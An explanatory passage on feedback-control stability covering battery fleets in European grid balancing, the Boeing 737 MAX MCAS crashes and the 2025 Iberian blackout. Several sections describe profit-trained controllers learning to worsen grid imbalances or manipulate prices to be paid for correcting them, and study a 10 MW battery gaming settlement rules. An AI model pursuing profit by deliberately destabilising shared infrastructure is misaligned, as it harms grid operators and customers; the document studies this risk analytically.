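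Better forecasts could reduce the power swings. A model trained on enough overshoots might learn that a surplus at noon tends to become a shortage by 12:05, and leave its battery idle. But if many companies trained similar models on the same history, their batteries might all stay idle, or all respond a minute earlier. A model trained to maximise profit could also learn to worsen an imbalance in order to be paid for correcting it, as TenneT feared people would.

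Controllers that learn would also make the withdrawn rule harder to enforce. The speed limit applied only when a unit was reacting to the balance delta, so an inspector would have to know why a battery had changed its power. With a handwritten program, the inspector could read the code and see which input triggered the change. If a neural network combined the balance delta with the weather, the battery's charge and a dozen market prices, even its owner could not say which was the reason. A general limit on how fast equipment may change its power would avoid this difficulty, because a meter can check it. The grid companies were already discussing such a limit in early 2025. Energie-Nederland objected that it would also slow down a company trying to make up for a sudden shortfall of its own, when speed helps everyone.

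## Simulations of many batteries following one price

In a simulation, researchers can do something no system operator would risk on a live grid, which is to keep adding batteries until implicit balancing stops helping. Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues (2026), in *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models*, did this for Belgium. They replayed the year 2023 in one-minute steps, each of which went as follows:

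1. The simulated operator adds the batteries' output to the historical imbalance and activates the cheapest reserves that cancel the total. It uses slower, manually activated reserves only when the automatic ones run out.
2. The simulator calculates an imbalance price from all the reserves activated so far in the quarter-hour.
3. The batteries receive this price two minutes late. Each one discharges at full power if the price is above an upper threshold, charges at full power if it is below a lower one, and otherwise stays idle.
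4. The batteries' response changes the imbalance, and with it the next price.

These controllers follow a fixed rule and do not account for their own effect on the price. The researchers set the thresholds using 2022 prices, weighing expected profit against the average of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes. A fifth of the capacity was set to maximise profit alone, a fifth was set to limit risk heavily, and the rest was in between.

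The operator's balancing cost was lowest with 200 MW of added batteries, about 12.5 per cent below the cost with none. It rose as more were added, and from 450 MW it was higher than with none.

A rough calculation shows why. If every battery responds at full power, the fleet shrinks an imbalance only when its capacity is less than twice that imbalance. A 200 MW fleet improves any imbalance above 100 MW, but a 450 MW fleet improves only those above 225 MW. Belgium's price formula treats anything above 150 MW as extreme, so the larger fleet would make every ordinary imbalance worse. The effect is weaker in the simulation because some batteries are idle at any moment.

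The owners still made money at 450 MW and above. Profit per megawatt fell steeply up to about 200 MW and only gradually after that, so owners had no financial reason to stop when their batteries began to do harm. But from 100 MW, the cautious batteries earned more than the middle group, probably because they acted only when the imbalance was large. The simulation keeps each battery's threshold fixed, but owners who could adjust theirs might therefore become more cautious.

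In the simulation, extreme one-minute imbalances became rarer as batteries were added, up to 200 MW. The distribution of one-minute imbalances shifted clearly as the fleet grew, but the distribution of 15-minute averages hardly changed, because shortages and surpluses within the same quarter-hour cancel out. For example, if the grid is 200 MW short for eight minutes and a 450 MW fleet then turns this into a 250 MW surplus for seven minutes, the average is a surplus of only 10 MW. Quarter-hour settlement therefore doesn't capture swings that the operator still has to correct.

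### Changing the price formula

Bruninx and colleagues also compared Belgium's current price formula with two that the Belgian operator, Elia, has proposed. Under the current formula, an average imbalance of less than 25 MW produces a neutral price, so companies have little reason to react. Beyond 25 MW the price can jump, and the most expensive manual reserve can set it even if Elia used very little of that reserve. One proposal replaces the jump with a smooth transition. The other weights the price of each type of reserve by the amount used, which makes extreme prices rarer.

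With few batteries, the current and smoothed formulas led to lower costs than the weighted one, probably because their extreme prices led more batteries to help. From 300 MW of batteries upwards, the weighted formula was cheapest because the extreme prices under the other two caused more overshoots. The weighted formula in effect lowers the gain of the loop. But costs fell and then rose under all three formulas as batteries were added, and the researchers concluded that preventing swings within the quarter-hour matters more than the choice of formula.

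### How far to trust the 450 MW figure

Bruninx and colleagues state three simplifications:

- **One-minute steps.** Elia activates automatic reserves every four seconds but publishes data only by the minute, so the simulation misses faster swings.
- **No reserves from abroad.** Neighbouring countries' bids are not public, and Belgium had not yet joined the European sharing platforms in 2023. Shared reserves could absorb some overshoots, but they also loosen the link between the Belgian imbalance and the price.
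- **A purely reactive operator.** The real operator also activates some manual reserves in advance, based on forecasts.

The equations also simplify the reserves, which cancel the whole imbalance within the same minute. On the Dutch grid, reserves can take five minutes to reach full power. The simulated operator pays for overshoots but always corrects them without delay, so on a real grid the harm might begin below 450 MW. The historical data also include the response of companies that were already following the price in 2023, so the 450 MW comes on top of that unknown amount.

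The figure therefore shouldn't be applied to another country, or even to Belgium today. The evidence that a threshold exists is much stronger, because one appeared under all three price formulas and the reason for it is simple.

### The theory of volatile prices

The older model of real-time pricing by Roozbehani and colleagues has a threshold too. In it, the operator assumes that demand in the next interval will equal demand in the previous one, and sets the price at the cost of producing the last unit needed.

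Let ε_D be the percentage by which demand changes when the price changes by 1 per cent, and ε_S the same for supply. The market is stable if

θ* = the largest value of |ε_D / ε_S| at any price < 1

In words, consumers must respond less strongly than producers at every price. If they do, and demand is also subject to random disturbances, the average proportional change in supply from one interval to the next is at most

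C / (1 − θ*)

where C depends only on the size of the disturbances. This limit is 2C when θ* is 0.5, 10C when it is 0.9, and 100C when it is 0.99. A market can thus become very volatile while it is still technically stable. The formula gives a ceiling, however, and actual volatility may be much lower. The stability condition is also cautious, since one of the researchers' own examples has a ratio of 2 and still settles.

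Consumers who ignore the price reduce θ*, because they add to demand but not to its response to price. Roozbehani and colleagues conclude that real-time pricing will not severely destabilise a grid if only a small share of the population is on it, and that it becomes a concern when a large share is.

Better forecasting by the operator helped only partly. Predicting demand from several past intervals instead of one didn't stabilise the market from every starting point once θ* exceeded 1.05, though it could still restore stability after small disturbances for values up to about 3. The forecasts were simple weighted sums, so a neural network might do better, but the result suggests that good forecasts can't be relied on to make up for a response that is too strong.

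### Two companies and one shortage

*Insights from Game Theory into the Impact of Smart Balancing* (Lips and Lens, 2025) reduces the problem to two companies. In a model of the German grid, a power station fails, leaving a shortage of 200 MW. Each company can respond with 150 MW or stay out. If only one responds, the shortage falls to 50 MW and that company gains g. If both respond, the shortage becomes a surplus of 100 MW and each loses l.

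| | B stays out | B responds |
|---|---|---|
| A stays out | Both get 0 | A gets 0, B gains g |
| A responds | A gains g, B gets 0 | Both lose l |

In an equilibrium, neither company can do better by changing its own choice alone. There are two equilibria in which exactly one company responds, and these are good for the grid, but companies that don't communicate have no way to agree on which one it should be. In the remaining equilibrium, each responds with probability p. A company is willing to leave its choice to chance only if responding earns the same on average as staying out, which earns nothing:

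(1 − p)·g − p·l = 0, so p = g/(g + l)

The chance that both respond and cause an overreaction is p².

In one case, the companies decide ten minutes into the quarter-hour, use equipment that changes its output by 20 per cent of capacity a minute, and face German prices. Lips and Lens calculate a gain of 0.27 and a loss of 0.11 for this case, on a scale where the largest gain and the largest loss add up to 1. Each company then responds with probability 0.27/0.38, or 0.71. Both respond in 50 per cent of games, causing an overreaction, even though neither company earns anything on average. Exactly one responds in 41 per cent of games, and neither responds in 8 per cent.

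The loss is small here because both companies decide late. The quarter-hour as a whole still counts as a shortage, so they earn money for the last five minutes, which offsets part of what they lose in the next quarter-hour. If they decide after one minute instead, the loss rises to 0.35 and the chance of an overreaction falls to 22 per cent.

Lips and Lens then let the companies learn. Each company kept one score for responding and another for staying out, and updated them using what each choice had earned or would have earned. It was more likely to pick the choice with the higher score. The table shows how often both companies responded after learning, averaged over 27 versions of the learning rule with 100 random starts each.

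| Pricing rule and time of decision | Fast equipment (400% a minute) | Slow equipment (20% a minute) |
|---|---|---|
| German, minute 1 | 15.6% | 17.5% |
| German, minute 10 | 24.9% | 25.5% |
| Dutch, minute 1 | 14.3% | 15.4% |
| Dutch, minute 10 | 19.2% | 23.1% |

If two companies each tossed a coin to decide whether to respond, both would respond in 25 per cent of games, so at best this kind of learning removed less than half of the overreactions. Some versions of the rule ended with overreactions in more than half of the games. But when the companies always picked the choice with the higher score, one usually learned to respond and the other to stay out, and overreactions fell to 0.5 per cent or less. The outcome depends heavily on how much randomness remains in the companies' choices after learning. Lips and Lens think some randomness is realistic for both people and machine learning.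 The learning did not produce endless cycles, because both companies want to avoid an overreaction.

Slower equipment makes overreactions slightly more likely but gentler. Two fast 150 MW batteries can add 300 MW within 15 seconds. If the reserves are already covering the 200 MW shortage, the grid briefly has a surplus of almost 300 MW. Batteries that ramp at 20 per cent a minute need five minutes to add the same 300 MW, and the reserves can withdraw in the meantime. Lips and Lens did not calculate the size of the overreactions, but they judge that slower ramping is better for stability overall.

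They are more critical of the Dutch decision to publish balancing data later, since companies may then wait to decide until late in the quarter-hour, when a mistake costs them less. They would prefer companies to know the possible gains and losses early, and to be able to communicate so that they can take turns.

Lips and Lens conclude that the risk is inherent in implicit balancing. Their model doesn't fully support this, because in it each company must offer either all of its 150 MW or nothing. If each could offer 100 MW, the two would close the gap exactly.

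### Profiting from a worse imbalance

A battery owner who understands the settlement rules may find it profitable to make the imbalance worse for a minute or two. Karimi Madahi, Bruninx and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Strategies in European Imbalance Settlement Mechanisms*, searched for such opportunities with a 10 MW battery and 2023 data from Belgium and the Netherlands. They fixed the energy the battery would take or deliver over a quarter-hour and used an optimisation program to set its output in each minute, accounting for the effect of that output on the price. They then compared the battery's profit with that of one running steadily.

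On the evening of 25 March 2023, Belgium had a slight surplus, and the battery earned money by charging. The program charged the battery in every minute except the seventh, when the operator was already cutting generation the most. In that minute it discharged the battery at full power. This forced the operator to use more extreme bids, and the price for the whole quarter-hour fell from −€85 to −€351 per megawatt-hour. Karimi Madahi and colleagues report an extra profit of €693, but this seems four times too high. The battery charged at an average of 2.6 MW for a quarter of an hour, or 0.65 megawatt-hours, so the price change was worth about €173.

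In another Belgian case, steady charging would have turned a surplus into a shortage and lost €305. The program instead discharged in the first minute, which triggered a manual reserve that stayed on until the end of the quarter-hour. Because that reserve cut generation, the battery could charge for the remaining time without reversing the surplus, and it made €195.

The Dutch examples are similar. In one, the battery charged during a shortage to drive up the price it would receive, worsening the imbalance for most of the quarter-hour. In the other, it paused whenever the grid was nearly balanced, to avoid the penalty for periods when the operator corrects in both directions. It also discharged for one minute to push the price down further, and ended up €550 better off than if it had charged steadily.

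All four strategies put extra strain on the grid in the minutes that set the price. They also required perfect knowledge of the whole quarter-hour in advance, which no real owner has. The researchers selected the examples, so the study cannot show how often such chances arise. Both Belgian cases had an average imbalance below 5 MW. Under the formula that Bruninx and colleagues describe as current, the price in such a quarter-hour would be neutral, and neither trick would work as described. Karimi Madahi and colleagues suggest settling accounts every five minutes, or taking into account how many minutes a company helped.

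### Does learning damp the swings?

Bruninx and colleagues suggest encouraging battery owners to use controllers that account for their own effect on the market. A simple example supports this suggestion. Suppose the grid is 200 MW short and the price is proportional to the shortage that remains. A single owner earns most by supplying 100 MW, because supplying more would lower the price too much. Two owners who each account for the other's supply provide 133 MW in total, and ten provide 182 MW. The total approaches 200 MW as owners are added but never exceeds it.

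Eschenbaum and Greber (2026), in *Market Power and Platform Design in Decentralized Electricity Trading*, used neural networks to control household batteries on a simulated trading platform. During training, each network could calculate how its own sales would change the price. The networks learned to hold back power in the evening, which raised the cost of buying from the wider grid by about 6 per cent compared with batteries that took the price as given. Most of this extra cost disappeared once three or more owners shared the storage. The study measured cost, not stability, and its prices adjusted without delay, so it gives only indirect evidence about swings.

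The restraint also depends on each owner predicting the others correctly. Suppose five owners each assume that the others will repeat their last move. Each first supplies 100 MW, so together they supply 500 MW against a shortage of 200 MW. Each then expects 400 MW from the others and charges at 100 MW, which takes the total to −500 MW. In the next round the total reaches 1,500 MW. With n owners, each round multiplies the total's distance from its settling point by −(n − 1)/2. The swings shrink with two owners, stay the same size with three, and grow with four or more. Controllers that model their own effect on the price can therefore still be unstable if they learn about one another from recent behaviour. Moving only part of the way towards the new choice each round would help, as averaging does in retraining.

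Prices can also discourage households from copying each other. *PowerMarketJax* (2026), a set of simulated electricity markets for testing learning systems, includes 1,200 households that trade solar power every 15 minutes. When only one household charged its battery at midday and discharged it in the evening, it gained about €1.13 a day. As more households adopted this schedule, midday prices rose and evening prices fell, and the schedule lost money once around 210 to 240 households used it. Some of the learning systems charged at midday, while others sold their stored energy and then kept their batteries nearly empty. Crowding did not cause such a loss in the Belgian simulation, but here it would give a learner a reason to stop using the schedule.

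*Model Predictive Control-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Implicit Balancing* (Karimi Madahi, Bruninx and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that combines a neural network with a forecast-based optimisation program. On Belgian data from 2023, the combination earned 16 per cent more than a learned controller alone and 54 per cent more than the optimisation program alone. It was designed to make a profit, and the comparison did not test what would happen if hundreds of owners used it. Karimi Madahi and colleagues note that earlier learned controllers assumed that a battery has no effect on the price, the same assumption that caused the overshoots in the Belgian simulation.

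The amount of battery capacity an owner controls probably matters more than the sophistication of the controller. A 1 MW battery hardly changes the price, so its owner has no reason to hold back, even with a perfect model of the battery's own effect. Its controller could earn money by countering the other batteries' overshoots, but only if it predicted their behaviour well. A company that controls 300 MW has an incentive to hold back, but also enough capacity to manipulate the price. A system trained only for profit could learn to do either, depending on the settlement rules.

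### Prices corrected by measurements from the grid

The operator can also set the price through a well-designed feedback loop. *Demand Response Under Stochastic, Price-Dependent User Behavior* (Cavraro, Bernstein and Dall'Anese, 2026) studies a utility that wants to keep the power flowing into a neighbourhood below a limit. The utility raises prices to reduce demand but doesn't know how strongly customers will respond, so it measures the total flow after every price change. The longer the flow stays above the limit, the harder the method pushes prices up, and it eases that push when the flow drops below the limit.

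The paper proves that the average error shrinks towards a minimum, provided that each price adjustment is small enough, a condition that again limits gain. This minimum depends on how random customers' behaviour is and how wrong the utility's estimate of their response is.

Cavraro and colleagues tested the method on a standard model of a local network with 37 connection points. Customers' true responsiveness varied randomly between 0 and 2, but the utility assumed it was 1 everywhere. With feedback, the flow stayed close to the limit. When the utility used the same assumption to calculate prices in advance, without measurements, it missed the target. With feedback, worse estimates made the prices less efficient, but the flow still met the limit.

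This is good evidence that a price response can be stable even if nobody can model it accurately. However, the simulated customers reacted immediately and, on average, in proportion to the price, and did not try to predict or influence it. Batteries that switch fully on or off at a threshold would be much harder to control, and so would systems that learned to wait for a better price.

### What the simulations leave out

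None of these studies simulates the situation of most concern, in which hundreds of separately trained controllers follow the same delayed price while the reserves lag behind. The many batteries in the Belgian simulation do not learn, and the German model has only two companies, which learn but have only two choices. The Belgian studies also share authors and much of their market model, so they are not fully independent.

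The simulations also do not model equipment failure. They calculate costs, prices and the activation of reserves, but not whether a swing would trip protective relays or cut off customers. They therefore support the claim that many similar controllers can cause swings in physical power, but not that those swings can cause a blackout.

The balancing simulations also assume that power can flow freely between any two places in a country. Nguyen, Van Der Holst and colleagues (2025) warn in *A congestion-dependent imbalance pricing mechanism for regions allowing passive balancing* that a response that helps the national balance can overload a local substation if many of the batteries are in the same area. A fleet well below the national threshold could therefore still be too large for one town. They propose removing the reward for such responses where the local network is already full.

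## The Boeing 737 MAX and a control system that trusted one sensor

The simulated batteries always read the true price, but two minutes late. A controller that reads a false measurement can do harm on its own. In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed minutes after take-off, killing 346 people, because a flight control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) acted on readings from a faulty sensor. MCAS followed a simple fixed rule and involved no learning.

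### What MCAS was for

The MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and tend to push the nose up when the wing meets the air at a steep angle. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on the first crash, gives two reasons for adding MCAS. Certification rules did not allow the controls to feel lighter as the aircraft approached a stall, in which the wing loses lift. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle enough like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training.

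MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. It responded to the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle exceeded a limit that depended on speed, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. When the angle fell again, MCAS moved the stabiliser back. This is a feedback loop, because pushing the nose down lowered the reading that had triggered MCAS.

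Each aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors and two flight control computers. Only one computer ran MCAS on a given flight, and it read only the sensor on its own side.

Pilots could stop or reverse MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but using them also reset it, and it acted again if the reading was still too high five seconds later. The design relied on pilots fully returning the stabiliser to a balanced position each time. If they made only short nose-up corrections, the remaining nose-down movement accumulated. According to KNKT, a crew could prevent this build-up by undoing each movement completely, by cutting power to the stabiliser's motor, or by leaving the trim switches alone, since MCAS would not act again without a reset.

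### Lion Air 610

Mechanics had replaced the left sensor on Lion Air's aircraft the day before the crash. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. The sensor still moved with the airflow, but its reading stayed over the limit even as the nose went down. As with the thermostat behind the ovens, the controller worked but responded to the wrong quantity.

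The flight left Jakarta at 06:20 on 29 October 2018. As the nose wheel lifted, the captain's control column began to shake, a warning of a stall, and his airspeed and altitude displays soon disagreed with the first officer's. At 06:22:33 the flaps were up, and the stabiliser moved nose-down for ten seconds, from 6.1 to 3.8 units. One unit is one degree, and zero is fully nose-down.

The crew extended the flaps for a while, which kept MCAS off, and then retracted them. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report on both crashes by the American accident investigators at the NTSB, counts more than 20 automatic nose-down movements over the next six minutes. The captain reversed almost all of them and kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet. The first officer was busy with a checklist for unreliable airspeed, and the captain didn't tell him how much trimming this took. At 06:30:48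 the captain asked him to take over.

| Time | Stabiliser movement | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 06:31:00 | MCAS, nose down for 8 seconds | 3.4 |
| 06:31:08 | First officer, nose up for 1 second | 3.5 |
| 06:31:15 | MCAS for about 3 seconds, then first officer for 1 second | 2.9 |
| 06:31:19 | First officer, nose up for 4 seconds | 3.4 |
| 06:31:27 | MCAS, nose down for 8 seconds | 1.3 |
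| 06:31:43 | MCAS, nose down for 4 seconds | 0.3 |

The stabiliser was at 5.4 units when this sequence began. By the end, the first officer was pulling on the column with about 100 pounds of force, but the aircraft was still descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute. The recording stopped at 06:31:54, a minute after he took control.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before. Even with a third pilot helping, they took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to cut power to the stabiliser's motor, and the control system activated 12 times before they did. They landed safely, but the captain's log entry mentioned neither the shaking column nor the uncommanded trim. The mechanics then followed procedures that could not have found a miscalibrated sensor.

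An alert that the two sensors disagreed would have pointed to the cause. Boeing had intended the alert to be standard, but a software error made it work only on aircraft with an optional display, which about 20 per cent of airlines had bought. Boeing discovered this in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety, and scheduled the fix for 2020.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302

After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, told pilots to respond to such an event by switching off the stabiliser's motor and leaving it off for the rest of the flight. The pilots in the second crash tried this remedy.

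EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the final report from Ethiopia's investigators, describes how the left sensor failed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Its reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right sensor showed no more than 15.3. The false value triggered a stall warning, made the airspeed reading wrong and produced a minimum safe speed that was far too high, so the autopilot lowered the nose to gain speed. The calculated minimum later exceeded the aircraft's maximum permitted speed of 340 knots, and no software rejected it.

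At 08:40:00 local time, with the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units in nine seconds. The captain trimmed nose up for two seconds, and five seconds after he stopped, MCAS acted again. He reversed the second movement, but only back to 2.3 units. About 38 seconds after the first activation, the pilots switched off the stabiliser motor, and a third MCAS command had no effect.

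Switching off the motor stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser too far nose-down, with no electric power to move it back. The first officer tried to trim by hand and reported that it was not working. For two and a half minutes the pilots held the nose up by pulling with an average force of 94 pounds. The engines stayed near take-off power, and the speed rose past 340 knots. At about 08:43:11 the crew switched the motor back on and trimmed nose up twice, very briefly. Ten seconds later MCAS acted for the fourth time, and the recording ended 23 seconds after that.

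The investigators disagree about the crew's role. According to Flightradar24, the Ethiopian report names only MCAS as the probable cause, and the American and French investigators took the unusual step of publishing separate comments. NTSB (2023) criticised the report for paying too little attention to human performance. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some participants thought the pilots' performance mattered even more than the design. The high speed and the restored motor give that view some support.

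Crew error does not make the design safe, however, because the safety assessment relied on the crew's correct response as the safeguard. One of the three crews who faced a false MCAS activation on these flights regained lasting control. Three flights are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they are enough to reject the assumption that a trained crew would reliably respond in time.

### A rating that depended on the pilots

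Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The rating assumed, as FAA guidance allowed, that pilots would recognise the problem easily, counter it without exceptional skill, and promptly trim away the force on the column. KNKT gives the assumed response time as three seconds.

The rating then determined how closely Boeing had to examine the design. A "hazardous" rating would have required a formal analysis of how each part could fail, which KNKT believes would have exposed the dependence on one sensor. A "major" rating did not, so the assumption about pilots removed the requirement for an analysis that might have shown how much the design relied on them.

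The permitted failure rates also differed. KNKT uses a limit of one failure in 100,000 flight hours for "major" and one in 10 million for "hazardous". The MAX fleet had flown roughly 500,000 hours with two sensors per aircraft, so one failure meant a rate of about one per million sensor-hours. That rate, estimated from a single event, meets the first limit but not the second. Boeing's longer record for all 737s has 25 stall warnings, mostly from faulty angle-of-attack sensors, in more than 240 million hours, or about one in 10 million, which is right at the stricter limit. These rates are too uncertain to justify letting a dangerous function depend on one part.

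Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator, but it moved the stabiliser directly instead of feeding MCAS a false reading. As the NTSB points out, the test pilots therefore faced none of the other effects of a bad sensor, such as the shaking column and conflicting speed readings. Engineers and test pilots also discussed repeated activations, but judged them no worse than a single one because they assumed that pilots would undo each movement.

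Pilots first reacted within the assumed three seconds but took longer to counter the trim, which mattered more. Lion Air's captain pulled back on the column in less than two seconds, but MCAS ran for ten seconds before he used the trim switches. On earlier 737s, pulling back cut off automatic nose-down trim. MCAS needed to push the nose down while a pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled that protection whenever MCAS was active.

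Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development. In March 2016 it raised the limit per activation from the original 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees at low speed. The stabiliser could move at most 4.2 degrees nose-down, so two uncorrected activations could now take it to its limit, compared with seven before. Boeing reviewed the hazard rating and left it unchanged. It told investigators that pilots had tried the larger movement in the simulator and rated it minor, but KNKT concluded that the tests never reached 2.5 degrees.

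Boeing briefed the FAA's flight-test staff on the change and updated a description of the system. But it did not update the safety assessment for the stabiliser, so the FAA's flight control specialists may not have known about the change. KNKT faults Boeing for this omission and the FAA for weak oversight. The FAA also accepted Boeing's proposal to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, on the grounds that it worked automatically in the background. Lion Air's crew therefore had to serve as the safeguard for MCAS without a description of it in their manual.

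### The redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months. Boeing describes three changes to MCAS, each of which interrupts a different step between a bad sensor reading and a crash.

| Change | Step it breaks | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS acts only if both sensors agree | A false reading becomes a command | Two sensors with the same fault can still agree |
| MCAS acts only once in response to a false reading | One command becomes a series | The first movement can still surprise the crew |
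| The pilot can always overcome MCAS by pulling on the column | The commands exceed what the pilot can counter | The pilot still has to notice and pull |

The first change would probably have prevented both crashes, since the sensors differed by about 21 degrees on one flight and by up to 59 on the other. Comparing two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, so MCAS has to switch off when they disagree. That is acceptable for a function the aircraft rarely needs, but if a controller that balances a power grid switched off, something else would have to take over.

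Boeing said the changes would prevent the flight control conditions of the Lion Air accident "from ever happening again". This is a reasonable claim about MCAS, but a bad sensor could still cause a false stall warning and conflicting airspeed readings, which the crew would have to make sense of.

### Would a learned controller have noticed?

The case for a learned controller is that it could check a suspicious reading against its other measurements. When the Ethiopian crew switched off the motor, the nose was pointing 2.5 degrees above the horizon. The aircraft was climbing at 350 feet a minute at 332 knots, so its path was about 0.6 degrees above horizontal. In steady flight with the wings level, the angle of attack is the difference between these two angles, or about 2 degrees. The left sensor was reading about 50 degrees higher. A controller trained on data from thousands of flights might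 well have learned this relationship and ignored the sensor.

But the check is a single subtraction, and an engineer could have written it into MCAS. The accidents are a good reason to use the available data, but doing so does not require a learned controller. A learned controller would have a clearer advantage in a plant with hundreds of imperfect sensors and no simple formula relating their readings.

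The opposite worry is that training may never teach a controller what to do when its sensors disagree. Suppose it estimates the angle of attack as

estimate = w × left reading + (1 − w) × right reading

If the two sensors always agreed in the training data, every value of w fits that data perfectly. With w at 1, the controller uses only the left sensor, as MCAS did on these flights. A 59-degree fault on the left sensor shifts the estimate by about 30 degrees with w at 0.5, and by 177 degrees with w at 3. All three controllers would score the same in any test with healthy sensors. A neural network has far more weights, and the same problem can be hidden among them.

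Adding faulty readings to the training data should help, but the controller would learn only about the faults its developers thought of. A controller trained on sensors that jump to absurd values, as in Ethiopia, might still accept a steady 21-degree error present from take-off, as in Indonesia. Boeing's engineers understood how MCAS worked and still left the bad sensor out of their simulator tests, so a developer's list of faults may well have gaps.

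The two 2025 trading experiments described earlier make it plausible that a learned plant controller could fail in a way nobody had listed. In one, swapped colour labels confused Hansen and Lee's language models. In the other, Dou and colleagues' traders amplified a small price shock. Neither experiment involved a physical sensor, so they don't show how common such failures would be or whether training on faulty readings would remove them.

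Unlike with a neural network, anyone who read MCAS's specification could see that it used one sensor, but the assessors never considered what would happen if that sensor was wrong. Engineers would have to find out by experiment how a learned controller depends on each sensor, feeding it readings that are stuck, offset, drifting or jumping. A controller with MCAS's six inputs would have 24 single faults to test in each flight condition. One with 100 sensors would have 400 single faults and 79,200 pairs, which engineers could test in a simulator but not on a real plant. Retraining could change the results, much as raising the MCAS limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees made the earlier tests out of date.

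A learned controller that compensates well for a bad sensor could also make it harder for a human to take over. Lion Air's captain compensated for the fault so effectively that his first officer did not realise how much correction the aircraft needed. A controller that silently corrects for a failing sensor could leave control-room staff equally unprepared, because they would learn of the fault only when the controller could no longer correct for it.

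## The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025

On 28 April 2025, the grid of mainland Spain and Portugal went from normal voltages to a total blackout in 84 seconds. Between 50 and 60 million people lost power. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that the grid lost all its demand, 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal.

ENTSO-E set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate the blackout. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes it as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and its first caused by excessive voltage. The panel found no single cause. Several steps that led to the collapse were sensible measures to protect one part of the grid, but they made the whole grid less stable.

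### Why quiet power lines raise the voltage

Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a grid, but voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current, varies from place to place. It depends largely on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its coils and capacitors 100 times a second without doing useful work. Voltage rises where equipment produces more reactive power than its surroundings absorb. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that reactive power cannot travel far, so something nearby has to absorb the excess.

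A transmission line both produces and absorbs reactive power. If V is the voltage and I the current, its net production is roughly

a·V² − b·I²

where a and b depend on the line. Halving the current cuts absorption to a quarter, so a busy line holds the voltage down and a quiet one pushes it up. A rise in voltage also feeds itself, since 5 per cent more voltage means about 10 per cent more production. Any measure that reduces the flow through the lines therefore tends to raise the voltage.

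Spain relied on conventional power stations to adjust their reactive power as the voltage changed. It also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but staff had to switch them by hand. Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. A solar plant that cut its output therefore absorbed less reactive power.

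Fewer units were scheduled to control voltage that day than on any other day in 2025, according to the *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, an American research institute. The Spanish government reported in June 2025 that one of the two units scheduled for the south-west, where much of the country's solar capacity is located, had broken down the evening before. EPRI's review notes that the unit was not replaced.

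### How damping the oscillations raised the voltage

The voltage became more variable from about 9:00, and soon after 10:30 it briefly approached the Spanish limit of 435 kV in part of the 400 kV network. At 12:03 power, frequency and voltage began to swing about 0.6 times a second. At one substation in Extremadura the voltage varied over a range of 32.7 kV. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the final report, says the panel traced this oscillation to power converters in southern Spain. Bialek attributes it to the controls of a single renewable plant, which the reports do not name.

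The swings died away after about five minutes. A slower oscillation followed at 12:19, in which Iberian generators swung against those further east, a pattern European operators know well. The Spanish system operator, Red Eléctrica, responded to both with standard measures, some agreed in advance with the French operator.

| Measure | Purpose | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnected ten 400 kV lines between 11:08 and 12:25 | Tie the grid together more firmly | Each line carried less current and absorbed less reactive power |
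| Cut exports to France from about 2,300 MW to 1,000 MW | Relieve the link between the two grids | Less power crossed Spain, so the voltage rose |
| Switched off eight reactors between 12:04 and 12:24 | Raise the voltage when it dipped | Fewer coils absorbed reactive power afterwards |
| Fixed the direct-current link to France at 1,000 MW of exports | Damp the swings | Spain would keep exporting even in a shortage |

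Red Eléctrica switched on five reactors between 12:26 and 12:28 as the voltage climbed. By 12:32 the oscillations had stopped and the voltage was below 420 kV, well within Spanish limits. ENTSO-E judges that the measures worked against the oscillations, but EPRI argues that the repeated swings show the operator treated the symptoms and left the cause in place.

### From 12:32:00 to 12:33:24

| Time | Event |
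|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | The voltage starts to rise. Over the next 48 seconds, large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of wind and solar power |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces begin to disconnect, removing 928 MW within about a second |
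| 12:33:19 | Spanish and Portuguese generators start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:20 | The link to Morocco disconnects |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

In the first minute, at least 208 MW of smaller wind and solar plants also disconnected, and demand on local networks rose by 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar panels switched off. Voltage at the Olmedilla substation rose from 413 to 428 kV in 57 seconds.

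The Granada transformer disconnected to protect equipment from overvoltage on its 220 kV side. The voltage on its 400 kV side was only 417.9 kV, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. Until then, the plants behind the transformer had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power. Losing them raised the voltage on the rest of the grid, as did the reduced flow through the lines.

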